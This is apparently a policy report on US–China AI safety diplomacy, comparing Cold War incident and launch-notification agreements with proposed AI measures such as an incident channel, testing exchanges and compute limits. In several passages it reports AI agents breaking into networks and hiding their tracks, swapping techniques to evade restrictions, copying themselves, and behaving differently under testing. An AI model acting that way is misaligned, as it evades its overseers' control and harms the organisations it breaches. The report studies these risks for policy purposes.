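Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents between American and Soviet forces fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. He also partly credits that agreement with the lack of serious incidents during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean.

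The agreement may not have caused the whole fall in incidents. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969 without an agreement, then increased again in 1970. The two governments signed soon after that increase, so incidents might have fallen again anyway. Relations were also improving, and the summit at which the governments signed the agreement also produced the first limits on their nuclear missiles.

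Changes in particular practices are better evidence. According to Winkler, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when his officers raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". Lehman served in the Reagan administration, which was unlikely to flatter Moscow. The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

The agreement covered only the high seas, and it worked least well where the two countries disagreed about whose ships could sail there. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The two governments settled that dispute in 1989 with a joint statement on when warships may pass through another country's waters.

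### Risk reduction centres and launch notices, 1987–1988

In the early 1980s, as relations worsened, many Americans feared that a misread signal or a third country could start a nuclear war. Soviet leaders worried more about a direct American attack, Gottemoeller and Zhukov write in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023). In 1983 a working group in Congress proposed "crisis control centres" in both capitals. In September 1987 Reagan's and Mikhail Gorbachev's governments signed an agreement for more modest centres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, these were for communication and did not manage crises.

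The American centre is in the State Department, and the Russian one is part of the defence ministry. The American centre runs three eight-hour shifts a day, has written procedures for each message and must always have a Russian speaker on duty, according to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. The centres opened in April 1988 and exchanged 1,800 messages that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1997 the American centre handled 15,000 notifications, about 41 a day, though many of these concerned agreements with other countries as well.

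These routine messages keep staff and equipment ready for an emergency. According to TIME, the hijacked plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, cut normal military communications with Russia, and the American centre then told Moscow that US forces were going on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia".

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents, which are closer to the dangers of AI. According to press reports, President Barack Obama used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, though Russia Matters lists the message as a use of the presidential hotline. The AI incident channel would require governments to admit their own accidents. Obama's message was an accusation, and neither government is publicly known to have used the cyber channel to admit a cyber accident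 of its own.

The launch notification agreement of May 1988 requires each side to announce, through the new centres, every test of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The notice must be sent at least 24 hours ahead, give the planned date, launch area and landing area, and is valid for four days. Alberque and colleagues know of no disruption to these notices since 1988. Russia said it kept sending them after its 2023 suspension of the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, and it notified Washington before firing a new missile at Ukraine in 2024.

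Advance notice of a missile or rocket launch helps only if it reaches the radar crew. In January 1995, Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

### Why enemies kept these agreements

The Cuban missile crisis and the crash near the USS Essex help explain why the two governments wanted agreements, but not why those agreements lasted long after the scares had faded.

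Rough equality probably helped more, especially at sea. By 1970 Soviet ships were gathering intelligence off American coasts, where the US Navy could easily harass them, so a rule that protected surveillance benefited both sides. The Soviet navy also gained prestige at home as the only Soviet service with a formal American counterpart, and its officers had a professional interest in keeping the arrangement going.

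Each side could also see for itself whether the other was following most of the rules. A captain can tell when another ship cuts across the bow, and satellites can detect a missile launch, which either government could then compare with the notice it had received. Neither government therefore needed inspectors. In contrast, nobody outside China can check whether Xi is keeping the Lima promise on nuclear decisions.

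More ambitious plans failed. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems. It never opened, because the two governments disagreed over missile defence and could not agree on money, tax and legal liability. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements lasted while broad and intrusive ones failed. That supports starting with modest agreements on AI, though an agreement can also last because it requires very little.

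### How China differs from the Soviet Union

Redden and Saunders found in 2012 that the conditions for the 1972 agreement largely did not exist between the United States and China. The two navies did not conduct similar surveillance of each other, political relations were becoming more competitive, and Chinese officers thought an incident was unlikely to escalate.

That last difference let China use the danger of a collision to discourage American patrols near its coast. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that China cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more". The Soviet navy, by contrast, wanted safe access to distant seas.

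Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, opposed a similar agreement with China. He argued that it would raise the Chinese navy's status, that the two governments interpreted the law of the sea in opposite ways, and that much of the harassment came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Both governments also disliked the comparison with the Cold War. China said such an agreement implied hostility, and the head of the US Navy made a similar point in 2011.

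Pedrozo's point about status is much weaker now, because China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and now has three. Later events better support his point about the law. In 2014 and 2015 the American and Chinese militaries adopted rules much like the US–Soviet ones, but China refused to apply them in waters where it claimed sovereignty, and the U.S. Naval Institute notes that confrontations continued.

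Chinese views vary, though. Ruhl cites Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing competition. China has also exchanged launch notices with Russia under an agreement signed in 2009, so it does not object to notification in principle. It has no such agreement with the United States, but it notified Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024.

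### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Use for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A line staffed day and night | Carries over | It needs trained staff and regular traffic, not inspections |
| Yearly review of incidents | Carries over | Engineers can compare records after the event |
| No limits on forces | Carries over | Neither side has to give up models or chips |
| A list of forbidden or reportable acts | Needs redesign | An intrusion is harder to classify than a near-collision |
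| Talks between professional counterparts | Needs redesign | Much of the expertise is in private companies |
| Standard signals | Needs redesign | A drone could signal that it has lost contact with its operator, but a hostile one could fake the signal |
| Checking by radar and satellite | Does not fit | Satellites can see a data centre but not what its computers are doing |

Ruhl suggests that an AI version of the 1971 agreement could include notices of major training runs. These would be only loosely comparable to missile launch notices, which explain an event that the other country will see and might mistake for an attack. Foreign radar operators would not see a training run, so they could not mistake it for an attack or check whether the notice was true. An AI agent's break-in to a foreign network is a closer parallel to a launch, because the victim might take it for an attack.

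The Soviet and American navies owned their ships and could order captains to obey the rules, but governments would need private companies to report what their AI models had done. Participants in a workshop described in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) could not say which model behaviour should count as an incident. They also asked how companies could report accurately while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

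Two proposals adapt the older institutions to AI. The American risk reduction centre has a director from the State Department and a military deputy. Elmgren and Koh would copy this arrangement but take the deputy from CAISI. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would include industry representatives and review incidents. They base this on the 1998 US–China maritime agreement, which Alberque and colleagues consider little more than a duty to meet. That agreement is a weaker model than the Incidents at Sea agreement, but China has accepted it.

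China's objection to American patrols matters little for civilian AI but applies fully to military drones. The National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, proposed an agreement modelled on Incidents at Sea to cover autonomous systems. Rules for how drones approach ships could work well in the open Pacific, where both navies want safe passage. But China would probably refuse to apply them near Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where a clash is more likely, as it did with the rules for crewed ships and aircraft.

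## Which agreements could come next

In his November 10 speech, Bessent said he expected the AI Dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment "in command" of the technology, and the direct line for incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Researchers and former officials in both countries have proposed going further. The table compares seven proposals, roughly from easiest to hardest.

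| Proposal | What each side would do | What it would reveal | How the other side would notice a breach | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, staff and drills for the incident channel | List reportable events, staff the line, practise | Response times, some company errors | A missed drill is obvious; a hidden incident may not be | US company lawyers; Chinese officials who must clear every message |
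| Exchange of testing methods | Compare how testers design and score tests | Possibly ways to draw out a model's hidden abilities | Empty briefings, or results nobody can reproduce | China hawks in Congress; Chinese security agencies |
| Written definition of human control | Publish the same text | An outline of military procedures | Almost impossible | The Pentagon; the PLA |
| No AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command | Keep AI agents out of those networks | Possibly which networks are nuclear | The victim may find an intruder but not know its purpose | Military hackers and spy agencies in both countries |
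| Measures against biological misuse | Screen DNA orders, secure laboratories | Little, if each side acts at home | Test orders for disguised sequences | US critics of Chinese biotech; Chinese officials wary of inspection |
| Danger signs that trigger consultation | Report a model that shows one | How advanced its developers are | Mostly leaks and whistleblowers | Developers and security agencies in both countries |
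| Limits on training | Cap the computing power behind a model | Where the chips are and what they do | Inspections and chip monitoring, still immature | Trump and many developers; Chinese planners and security agencies |

### Rules and drills for the incident channel

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes that officials start sharing information before the two countries agree on rules for what to report and who should answer. Negotiators could spend months on the wording of those rules. Under his "selective sharing", described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), officials would begin with limited information about incidents that worry them, including information that is already public, and "build this as we go along".

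Officials could, for instance, go through the Medicare breach together and say at what point each government would have wanted a call. Neither would give away a secret, and after half a dozen such cases they would have the beginnings of a threshold. The finished rules would need a shared definition of an incident, the type and size of incident that governments must report, and a list of who receives what information, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

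The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has also proposed joint or parallel exercises based on AI scenarios, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. One exercise might begin with an unannounced message from Washington that an American AI agent has entered a hospital network in Chengdu. The Chinese duty officer would have to confirm receipt, find an engineer to check the hospital's logs and reach someone in the armed forces. Both governments would learn how long each step took.

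Chinese officers would still need approval before replying, and American companies would still fear lawsuits, but both obstacles look manageable. Chan said in October that the November session could feasibly produce a structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. That session does not seem to have taken place, so officials still have to set up both.

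### Who would exchange testing methods

CAISI would handle the exchange for the United States. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order them to delay a release. Other parts of the government have more power. MacCarthy and Schonander write that in June 2026 the US government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, and that the company temporarily withdrew one of them from public use.

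Bessent's speech did not name a Chinese counterpart. The most likely one is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025 to engage with foreign AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The association has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or postpone a release. That power belongs mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose reviews focus on chatbots' output.

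Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best technical match for CAISI. It has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). A useful Chinese delegation would therefore include the laboratory's testers and someone from the Cyberspace Administration who could act on what they learned. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might instead send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. His presence would give the talks political weight but could crowd out the technical discussion.

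Singer compares model tests to crash tests for cars, but notes that models keep changing after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. He suggests that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams. China Daily reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment adds two harder problems, which are measuring the risk of losing control of a model and testing models when some may behave differently once they detect that they are being tested.

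Chinese participants would want an exchange between equals. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing evaluation and red-teaming methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into review procedures that the United States alone had defined. MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this by having each side describe its practices and then decide for itself what to adopt, without bargaining.

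Both teams in the exchange could run the same test on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and compare scores, so neither country would have to give access to its best models. If one team could not reproduce the other's claimed result using the method described, it would know that the briefing was incomplete or wrong.

In DigiChina's forum, the industry analyst Paul Triolo says Washington should at least consider letting China use advanced models to defend its infrastructure. Anthropic's programme for defensive use of Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but started without any Chinese institutions, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander, who would leave such access off the agenda, report that Triolo himself calls it "politically radioactive" in Washington.

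### What rivals can share safely

Bucknall and colleagues examined whether countries can work together on AI safety without helping each other build stronger or more dangerous systems. They assessed four kinds of research for the risk that joint work might advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to commit sabotage.

Shared protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents or standards for protecting model weights, did best. They mostly consist of what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little, though governments and companies may try to shape a standard in their own favor.

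Research on verification, meaning ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or its hardware, also did well. The researchers compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might secretly add a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.

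Shared infrastructure was harder, because computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous systems. Software for running tests is less sensitive, and Britain and Singapore have both built testing packages that other governments have used.

Testing, the subject Bessent chose, was also in the harder half. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers try to get its best performance, and the same techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

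These are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and the paper leaves the benefits of cooperation for later work. Still, the paper helps divide up Bessent's topic. CAISI could share test software, scoring methods and designs for the sealed environments where testers run risky models. It should be much more careful with techniques for drawing out hidden abilities. Singer draws a similar line and would also withhold specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

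Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States shared safety technology with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. An AI technique that stopped models from copying themselves might meet the same conditions. Many other safety techniques would not, because they also make models more useful.

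### A written definition of human control

Xi speaks of keeping AI under human "control", while Bessent speaks of human "judgment", the Pentagon's preferred word. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes building on the Lima statement with detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks of AI in nuclear command. He thinks a total ban there is unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses are unacceptable. He would also invite Britain, France and Russia to join.

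A useful text would have to specify who decides, what evidence that person sees, and whether that person can stop the action once it has begun. For nuclear weapons, it could require the safeguards suggested by the ten-minute warning case, such as separate satellite and radar evidence. Those safeguards would be unworkable for a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile. Negotiators would do better to define control of nuclear decisions and leave other weapons for later.

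Scholars could do some of the drafting. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of US–China dialogues at think tanks and universities. Participants in one of them, run by Brookings and Tsinghua, have already worked on shared definitions of AI terms. But the armed forces would have to approve the draft. The Pentagon would want to keep its flexible standard of "appropriate" judgment, and the PLA would have to publish more about its procedures than it likes to.

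Neither government could check whether the other was following the definition, so compliance would depend on each government's own reasons, as it does with the Lima statement. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the Lima announcement, not the policy itself.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Cai and Sun want red lines for AI in nuclear command, and Triolo has proposed them for AI-enabled cyber operations in general. A narrower pledge would commit each government not to use AI to attack the networks the other uses to control its nuclear weapons.

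AI makes such attacks more likely to happen by accident. An AI agent ordered to map a military network might follow a connection into a nuclear one without any officer deciding it should. The defenders would see an intruder in the system that lets their leaders retaliate, and might conclude that a first strike was coming.

The main difficulty is that nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles. American commanders would want to disrupt the DF-26's communications in a war over Taiwan, so they would resist a pledge that protected those communications. To mark out the protected networks, China would have to tell the United States which ones they are.

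Intelligence agencies would object too. Hackers break into a network in much the same way whether they mean to read messages or shut it down, so a victim that found an intruder could not be sure the pledge had been broken. The victim might also keep quiet to avoid revealing how it detected the intrusion.

Still, neither side benefits if the other loses control of its nuclear weapons. The two presidents could make the pledge in parallel statements without listing any networks, and each could order its hackers to stop and withdraw any AI agent that reached a nuclear system. The pledge would be worth having even though nobody could check it. MacCarthy and Schonander think such red lines are more than the next phase of talks can achieve, and would wait until regular exchanges had built some trust.

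### Measures against biological misuse

The two countries' strongest shared interest is in biology, but effective measures require laws, money and enforcement, so they are harder to deliver than a one-sentence pledge. Each government could require every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. Both could also raise security standards at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Singer says these standards eventually need to rise worldwide.

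Test orders are a fairly good way to find out whether suppliers comply. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Each government could run similar tests at home and tell the other how many suppliers had failed, without naming customers or explaining how it disguised the fragments.

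Suspicion would be the biggest obstacle. Many American politicians believe the Covid-19 pandemic began in a Chinese laboratory and would attack a joint programme that gave Chinese institutes American money or methods. The American government also treats some of China's largest biotech companies as security risks. Chinese officials would probably see a proposal to inspect laboratories as another attempt to blame China for the pandemic.

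Parallel domestic rules avoid most of these problems. Scientists have already agreed on principles. In 2021, Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and a worldwide network of science academies published joint guidelines on preventing the misuse of biological research. The guidelines are voluntary, and a screening law in each country would do far more to prevent misuse.

### Danger signs that trigger a call

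Another proposal would have the governments consult when a model shows a dangerous ability in testing, before it causes the harm that the incident channel covers. Chinese and Western scientists suggested a list of such abilities at an unofficial meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The list included a model copying or improving itself without human approval, deceiving its developers, or helping to make weapons of mass destruction.

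Chinese experts take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. Cai includes it on her list for talks, and researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, wrote in May 2026 that it could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to aisafetychina.

The signs need much tighter definitions before officials can use them. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves, an American one in 50% of trials and a Chinese one in 90%. The researchers had given the models tools and told them to do it. If those trials counted, the sign would already have appeared in 2024. A better trigger might be a model copying itself to an outside computer without being told to. "Self-improvement" is even harder to define, because developers already use models to write code and check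 experiments, and there is no obvious point at which a helpful assistant becomes a system that improves itself.

A report would also reveal how far a developer had got. If an American laboratory found that its model could improve itself with little help, reporting this would show Beijing that the United States had made a major advance. China might respond by slowing development alongside the United States, or by speeding up and taking more risks. Developers would object to the loss of secrecy. A government that chose not to report would probably go undetected unless an employee revealed the finding.

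A modest version could still work. The two governments could first agree on how to test for one warning sign, probably a model copying itself unprompted, and promise to consult each other only if a model did this outside a test. Consulting would not oblige either side to stop work, which would make the promise easier to accept but less useful if the system was already out of control.

### Limits on training the most powerful systems

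The most ambitious proposal is a limit on how much computation developers may use to train a model. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ per chip. Reaching the limit would then take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, or 8,000 for a year.

To enforce the ceiling, inspectors would need an inventory of advanced chips in both countries and in any foreign data centres their companies use. They would also need evidence of how the chips had been used, since the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In a design that the researcher Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, and inspectors can later compare the snapshots with the developer's records. The chips would have to resist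 tampering, and somebody would have to track their sale so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Bucknall and colleagues say such methods are still at an early stage and recommend backing them up with spot checks of chip shipments. Inspectors inside a data centre might also learn about its security systems. A Chinese company that declared smuggled Nvidia chips would also be admitting that it had obtained them in violation of American export controls.

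The limit would also need frequent revision. Researchers at Epoch AI, an American institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that once required 10²⁶ operations would require about an eighth as many two years later.

Such a limit is not politically possible for now. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), and there is no sign that Xi has offered a cap. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said "the short answer is no" when asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily. He cited the two countries' different views of the risk and the lack of data for such negotiations. Another scholar told China Daily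 (2026) in June that even agreeing on where and how AI can be used would be "a tall order".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, thinks the two countries should not wait. It expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. In 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100 chips. That limit is about a twentieth of what outside experts estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. MIRI argues that monitoring will get harder as training becomes more efficient and as production spreads beyond the few companies that now make nearly all advanced chips.

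The argument about timing is sound even if catastrophe is much less likely than MIRI believes. But a government that believed MIRI's forecast would still need a way to verify that its rival had stopped, and much of what that requires doesn't exist. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested a middle position, with safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and would place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Beijing is unlikely to accept limits that fall more heavily on China.

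The United States and China could start on verification long before they agreed on a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests in 1974 but had still not ratified it by 1988, partly because they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. That year their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar on a small scale, by checking a declared training run on a few hundred older chips. Bucknall and colleagues place verification research among the safest subjects for rivals to share, so such a test would be a fairly easy first step toward a limit, the hardest of the agreements to reach.

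### Proposals for Miami

By early December, neither government had published a list of AI proposals for Trump and Xi's meeting in Miami. Bessent mentioned the meeting in his November speech but did not link any part of the AI Dialogue to it. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen included a promise of an action plan for the wider relationship but did not name an AI agreement for Miami.

The G20 summit itself offered little more prospect of an AI agreement. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said in July that Washington had hollowed out the summit's agenda. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States wanted no new AI oversight bodies.

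The most likely subjects were therefore the three Bessent had already named. Staffing the channel and setting a date for experts on testing to meet would need little more than the presidents' approval. The two militaries would need much longer to define human control.

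## The case for and against talking

The agreements within reach are modest, and experts in both countries disagree about whether such agreements are worth the effort. Part of the dispute is confusion, because supporters and critics of talks are often arguing about different claims.

### Useful, harmless or worth the price

A supporter of talks may mean that they do good, that they do no harm, or that they are worth what a government gives up for them. Any one of these can be true without the others. Over ten years, a warning line might keep officials from mistaking two AI accidents for attacks, but also lead them to treat silence on the line as an all-clear and so fail to investigate a third incident. The line would have helped in two cases and hurt in one. If Washington had shelved a chip rule to get the line, the value of that rule would also count against it.

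Imran Khalid's *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) presents cooperation as the "cheaper (and safer) alternative". The meetings themselves require few people and little time, with Geneva occupying about 18 officials for seven hours. But sceptics mostly worry about concessions. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation argues in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) that avoiding a bad bargain is better than announcing results that aren't worth the concessions. His argument is a reason to scrutinise what is conceded, but it doesn't show that the meetings are useless.

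### What supporters expect

The best argument for talking is that AI accidents now look like attacks. Khalid notes that nearly 700 OpenAI agents coordinated the July break-in at Hugging Face and then covered their tracks. Anyone who found such an operation in a government network would have good reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations that month, and that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Models from both countries have therefore misbehaved, and no other pair of governments has authority over so many of the developers.

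Talks can also correct mistaken beliefs about the other side. Bessent said on September 8 that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, recommends that American officials ask their counterparts outright whether China is open to slowing down. According to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that unless leaders can see some of the other side's safety work, they "will understandably assume the worst". In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), Sheehan and Julian Gewirtz accept that neither country is ready to slow down, but think the two still have "plenty to talk about".

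Other supporters stress the value of having contacts before a crisis. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman argue for sustained talks despite the rivalry, drawing on seven years of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks. The Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have met Western colleagues in Venice to discuss those risks, as Gardels describes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

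Supporters also say that talks give leaders a reason to study the risks, since leaders need to be briefed on whatever is on a summit agenda. The evidence for this is weaker. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The two governments held no official AI talks in that period, so Chinese researchers evidently didn't need them, though politicians might. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, and a government that has to discuss testing with foreigners may start asking the other five why they didn't.

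### Relief from controls, and delay

Many American sceptics expect Beijing to use the talks to seek looser export controls, or to stall. Liu worried that Beijing could also use the Board of Investment, which came out of the May summit too, to press for looser restrictions in return for purchases. Harding quotes an estimate that the United States has only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If that is right, a year of talks during which Washington froze its controls would take up at least a third of that time.

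Washington didn't freeze export controls, though, and China kept talking after the November chip rule. The objection holds only in a narrower form, because the earlier delay in blacklisting Chinese companies was a real setback, whatever its main purpose.

Chinese sceptics have the opposite fear. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China. According to the Center for American Progress, a CCTV post set two conditions for discussing AI. Washington should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and it should prove that any rules also bind American companies. The think tank considers the second condition mostly met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent audits of frontier models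 from 2028. That assessment is generous, since no audit has taken place and the federal framework for reviewing models is secret. But neither condition is unreasonable, and an American negotiator could use the first to keep chips off the agenda.

### Promises that may not hold

The 2015 cyber pledge gives sceptics good reason to doubt Chinese promises. As newer examples, Harding cites China's promised soybean purchases, which had only recently picked up by September, and its order for Boeing aircraft, which was reportedly falling apart. He doubts that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce will "meaningfully constrain" China.

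Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, replies in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such brakes would answer Harding's objection, but they mostly don't exist for limits on training, so the objection still applies to those limits.

A better reply is to choose promises that are useful even if the other side breaks them. The Center for American Progress suggests that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. Even if only the Americans published theirs, Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models that people use everywhere, including in the United States. The same reasoning applies to much of the incident channel, because an American warning can prevent a misunderstanding even if China never sends one.

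Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University doubts the channel for a reason that doesn't depend on Chinese dishonesty. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), he calls it "unlikely to be useful" because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating in a crisis. The history of unanswered calls supports him. A one-way warning would still help, but the United States would learn little about Chinese accidents, and American officials would have to avoid treating silence as good news.

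### What each side might learn

Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, wants talks partly because they show where China is heading. In July she asked an audience whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", Chow reported. A Chinese security official could cite that remark as a reason to cancel the next meeting. Intelligence that helps one side at the other's expense gives that side a reason to attend, but it is not a shared benefit.

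Both governments already take precautions. After the Beijing summit, the American delegation had instructions to throw away everything its members had received in China, according to the Heritage Foundation. Officials also choose what to say in a briefing. As Bucknall and colleagues argue, the danger depends on the subject, so this objection applies to some joint tests of models but not to a warning line, an exchange of reporting rules, or talks in general.

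### The look of progress

Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the September summit "pageantry and procrastination". Such critics worry that leaders will announce a dialogue, take credit for it and put off harder work.

Bill Drexel argued in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) that the harder work is to outcompete China. He thought China's poor safety culture was probably the greatest source of danger, and that spreading American AI might do more good than limited safety agreements. He also warned that American talk of catastrophe puts off developing countries, which China can then win over with a more hopeful message. The events of 2026 weaken part of this argument, since many of the known breakouts involved American models. Drexel still wanted Washington to keep up its diplomacy on AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety. Of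 the four areas he examined, he rated catastrophic risk the best prospect for cooperation, though only "medium-low".

Supporters answer that small steps come first. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with narrow, practical measures and built larger systems on them. But these examples are all successes. The joint warning centre that Russia and the United States planned for Moscow was also a practical measure, but it never opened.

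Little evidence so far suggests that the talks have displaced tougher action at home. In the months before the September summit, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration created a secret system that amounts to licensing for American frontier models, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The risk of displacement will grow in January, when a new Congress may take up AI bills and the White House could cite the dialogue as a reason to wait.

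This is the strongest of the objections to talking at all. It applies even if both governments act in good faith but are busy, and the answer to it depends on follow-up that has barely begun.

### Countries outside the room

Liu also warned in May that American allies may learn of decisions, including those on Taiwan and technology controls, only after they are made. The US–China channel for AI incidents leaves out other countries that have already been affected, so Australia and Germany would not have learned of the incidents there through it. OpenAI's agents entered a health portal in Australia and, according to Khalid, used an abandoned German wiki to swap techniques for evading their restrictions, posting about 18,000 times.

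The usual reply to this objection is that the two governments can consult others. The Center for American Progress recommends that Washington coordinate with its allies before seriously considering joint tests with China, and GCSP notes that parts of a shared approach are also emerging in Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi. The objection is sound, but it supports adding more lines of communication and sharing reports more widely, since closing the line between the two largest developers of AI would not help Australia.

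### Verdicts on the three summits

Harding was fairly satisfied with the Beijing summit in May, calling it a successful "maintenance check" that preserved the truce and won some trade deals without harming American security. Liu saw the new boards as a way to manage disputes, useful because they give both sides a forum where they can resume bargaining. Neither analyst said much about AI, understandably, since the governments had announced little about it.

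The September summit divided opinion more sharply. Bresnick saw little progress on AI and thought binding rules were out of consideration because neither government wanted to slow development. He also thought Beijing was optimistic about managing near-term risks. The best realistic outcome, in his view, was for each side to understand the other's position better. Thorbecke, a supporter, had proposed a similar measure of success two weeks earlier. Analysts who spoke to ABC News also considered substantial cooperation unlikely soon, but thought modest steps could lead to deeper ties.

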